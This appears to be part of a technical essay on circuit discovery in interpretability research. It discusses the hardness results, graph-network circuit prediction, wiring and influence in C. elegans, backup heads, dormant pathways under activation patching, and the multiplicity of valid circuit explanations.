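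The wiring can still shorten the search if a circuit has to be connected. There are about 3.6 × 10^29 groups of ten units among 4,096. On the grid, 149 million of them are connected. The random graph has more, about 3.4 trillion if short loops are ignored, partly because each unit has eight lines instead of four. Even there, requiring a circuit to be connected excludes nearly all groups. In a dense transformer, the requirement excludes only groups of heads that all lie in the same layer.

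No algorithm is likely to make the search fast in every case. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of neurons in successive layers. One problem they consider is finding at most u neurons that, on their own, give the same output as the whole network on one input. This problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

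Many variants are at least as hard, including some that require the circuit to work on every input. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. For the hard variants, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation, so accepting a nearly optimal answer doesn't remove the difficulty either.

Some more modest questions are easy, such as finding a circuit that works and has at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes it fail. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, some removal must turn a working circuit into a failing one, because the whole network works and the empty one doesn't. Binary search finds such a removal in 12 tests for 4,096 neurons. The circuit just before that removal has the known breaking point, though it may also contain many unnecessary neurons.

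These hardness results concern the worst case, and real networks may be easier. The low errors in the benchmark show that efficient methods often find circuits that work, but they don't show that these circuits are the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues analysed depth, width, the number of units, and the sizes of weights and biases, but not diameter or expansion, so their results don't show that short paths cause the difficulty.

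### Whether wiring still helps the search

Apart from distances, the wiring graph also shows which connections meet at the same component and may interact, which might help identify circuits. Tan and colleagues tested this by training a graph neural network to predict circuits. For each connection in a small transformer, the network received the signals on the original and counterfactual inputs, along with gradients. It could pass messages between related connections before predicting which belonged to the circuit.

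The training data came from 25 model-task pairs, and the test data from 16 others. Most of these came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that other researchers had trained to contain known circuits. Tan and colleagues added eight that they had trained in the same way. The median score on the test cases, on the same scale as the benchmark's known circuit, was 0.946 with messages and 0.926 without. In the earlier version of 9 August 2026, the scores were 0.902 and 0.825, so the apparent benefit of the graph shrank from 0.077 to 0.020 when the researchers revised the experiment.

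Messages helped more on a stricter test, in which the predicted circuit could have no more connections than the true one. They raised the median share of chosen connections that were correct from 38 to 53 per cent, and the share of the true circuit recovered from 30 to 46 per cent.

Tan and colleagues also let every component exchange messages with every other component, to see whether the actual wiring mattered. The table gives median scores for five kinds of graph network, all trained in one way.

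| Graph network | Actual connections | No connections | All possible connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirGraphConv | 0.944 | 0.905 | 0.940 |
| DirGCN | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
| DirSAGE | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| DirGAT | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.955 |
| DAGformer | 0.862 | 0.889 | 0.935 |

Using the actual connections gave the best result in three of five cases, but it usually beat using all possible connections by less than 0.01, which is within the variation between training runs. Most of the benefit may therefore come from considering connections together, regardless of the actual wiring.

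ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, did better on the strict test without any graph learning. It recovered 56 per cent of the true circuit, and 71 per cent of the connections it chose were correct. These experiments suggest that graph structure can add a little to what interventions and gradients already provide. They don't show whether this would hold in large language models, where no circuit is known to be correct.

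### Wiring and influence in a worm

Neuroscientists have compared a wiring diagram with interventions across most of a small nervous system. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 188 neurons in its head, and researchers have mapped their physical connections. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light while recording the activity of the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

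By a strict statistical criterion, 6 per cent of these pairs were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Pairs fewer hops apart were more likely to be functionally connected, so there was some hop locality. But functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 hops apart, and many neurons with a direct physical connection reliably showed no response.

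Randi and colleagues then built a simulation from the wiring diagram, estimating the strength of each connection from the number of contacts and its sign from gene activity. Pairs that the simulation predicted to respond strongly tended to respond more, but across all pairs its predictions were worse than assuming the same average response for every pair. Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the measurements helped, but agreement remained poor as long as the simulation contained only the known connections.

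One reason is that neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that diffuse to other cells. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. The responses were weak or absent in mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for this kind of release. A search across the head found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way.

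The measured influences also predicted which neurons were active together in undisturbed worms better than the wiring-based simulation did, which supports the third reply. However, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes wiring diagrams as probably necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for understanding a nervous system.

The comparison has limits. The worms had been genetically altered and moved less than normal ones, and the researchers held them still during the recordings. The researchers also activated only one neuron at a time, so they didn't measure how the effects of several neurons combine. A wiring diagram without weights can mislead in both cases, but an artificial network has no signals outside its connections, and researchers know every weight exactly, so the complete set of weights determines every influence.

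### Difficulties that grow with connectivity

An intervention can hide a unit's role if another unit compensates. Suppose a head P adds 4 to the output, and a later head B adds whatever P leaves missing:

B = max(0, 4 − P)

Y = P + B

Normally P is 4, B is 0 and Y is 4. If a researcher ablates P, B rises to 4 and Y stays the same, so P seems irrelevant even though it normally produces all of Y. If the researcher also holds B at 0, Y drops to 0, which shows that the direct effect of P is 4. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) reports backup heads of this kind in GPT-2 small, which take over part of the copying when researchers ablate the name-mover heads.

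Holding other units fixed doesn't help if two units are active together and either is enough to produce the effect. If Y = max(P, B) and both are 4, ablating either one alone changes nothing, but restoring P in a counterfactual run where both are 0 raises Y to 4. If the effect requires both units, as in Y = min(P, B), restoring either one alone does nothing, but ablating either one removes the whole effect. Researchers therefore need both ablation and restoration tests, and sometimes need to test several units at once. Tan and colleagues note that standard methods may recover only part of a redundant mechanism.

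Short paths make backups harder to find because more units can react to an ablation. In the model with 32 layers of 32 heads, any of the 992 later heads could compensate for a head in the first layer. If two heads might compensate together, there are 491,536 pairs to consider. Researchers can avoid this search by holding all later heads fixed if they want only the direct effect, but they have to let some of those heads respond to find out which ones compensate.

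Interventions can also combine values that each occur in normal operation but never occur together. In the three-unit example, M is always twice X, but patching M alone sets M to 2 while X remains 0. Suppose a fourth unit computes M − 2X and adds the result to Y. This unit outputs 0 on every ordinary input, but it outputs 2 when a researcher patches M. The measured indirect effect is then 8 instead of 6, because the patch activates a pathway that is never active in normal operation.

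This can happen with real features. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues patched a direction that seemed to represent a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating a perpendicular direction in the same small subspace had the same effect, so the result didn't show that the model used the first direction. The same problem could affect tests of low-rank channels, because researchers also test those by patching a few directions.

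A network with more paths can contain more of these dormant pathways. As in the Ising model, values that researchers choose can have effects that typical values do not. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking all patched values from the same run and checking that the resulting activity resembles activity on ordinary inputs. They can also test predictions without intervening. For example, researchers used the bracket-counting circuit to predict correctly that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes.

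For similar reasons, changing a behaviour by editing a unit doesn't show that the unit normally produces it. Suppose a unit Z is always 0 but connects to Y with weight 0.5. Setting Z to 12 raises Y by 6, as much as patching M does, although Z plays no part in the behaviour. Successful edits at places with no special role are therefore unsurprising. Adolfi and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues that questions whether locating a behaviour tells researchers where to edit it.

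In an expander, almost every unit has a path to the output, so a large enough edit to almost any unit could change the output. In the linear network with random weights of size 0.2, a typical single input would have to change by about 2,000 to move an output by 1. Limiting edits to a unit's normal range would rule out most successes that depend on such large changes. But many small edits in the right directions can still have a large combined effect, so researchers should also check that blocking the unit stops the behaviour in unedited runs.

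Several circuits may also fit one behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

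As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. These layers are fully connected, so the number of connections also rose, from 10 to 40. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra neurons from that of extra connections, but alternative circuits require alternative routes, and a chain with one neuron per layer has only one route from input to output.

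Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Perhaps networks that have to do many things have less capacity left for redundant circuits, in which case the problem would be smaller in language models. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

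Researchers can partly address this by requiring more than sufficiency. A circuit that computes XOR on its own may not be what the full network relies on, so researchers can test it by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else in place. The pruned circuits in weight-sparse transformers passed that test. If several circuits remain, researchers can report the units common to all minimal sufficient circuits, which Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit. That set is unique, although redundancy can make it very small.

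### Difficulties that do not depend on wiring

Even when researchers agree on a circuit, they may disagree about what it computes. XOR is equivalent to "A or B, but not both", and also to "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues searched one small network for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of these two algorithms. They tested each match with interchange interventions, in which they copied a step's value from a run on one input into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms.

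The problem becomes extreme if the mapping between neurons and steps can be any function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted mappings can fit any algorithm to any network, because a complicated enough mapping can compute the algorithm itself. If a layer has a different pattern of activity for each of the four inputs to XOR, a lookup table can translate those patterns into the steps of either algorithm. For each intervention, the table can also supply a pattern that makes the network produce the required output.

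This would happen in a sparse network as easily as in a dense one, because the mapping needs only a layer that preserves the relevant information. Restricting the mapping to simple forms, such as a few directions in a layer, allows a hypothesis to fail. Mueller and colleagues give an example with two-digit addition, where a model might store whether to carry a one from the units column. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry, so copying the "no carry" value from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best match they found gave the predicted answer in only 66 per cent of these tests.

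The restriction is an assumption, since a model might represent the carry in a more complicated way. Researchers can check whether a mapping is too flexible by fitting it to an untrained network. If it fits the untrained network equally well, its match with the trained model provides no evidence about what training produced.

Lin and Liu argue that papers often leave such assumptions unstated. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate dormant ones, and the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. The 85 perfect circuits for XOR illustrate the problem, because they all pass the same test.

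The survey is weaker evidence about the whole field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Two people coded a further 30, but they saw only abstracts and basic details, which can't show whether the full text contains such a section. Lin and Liu's recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, state its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

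Researchers can state their assumptions for any network, but supporting them takes more work when the network is highly connected. In a single chain of units, they can list every pathway that a patch might affect. For a head in the first layer of a large transformer, the best available evidence may come from testing all the later heads outside the circuit together, and repeating the test with patches from several different inputs.
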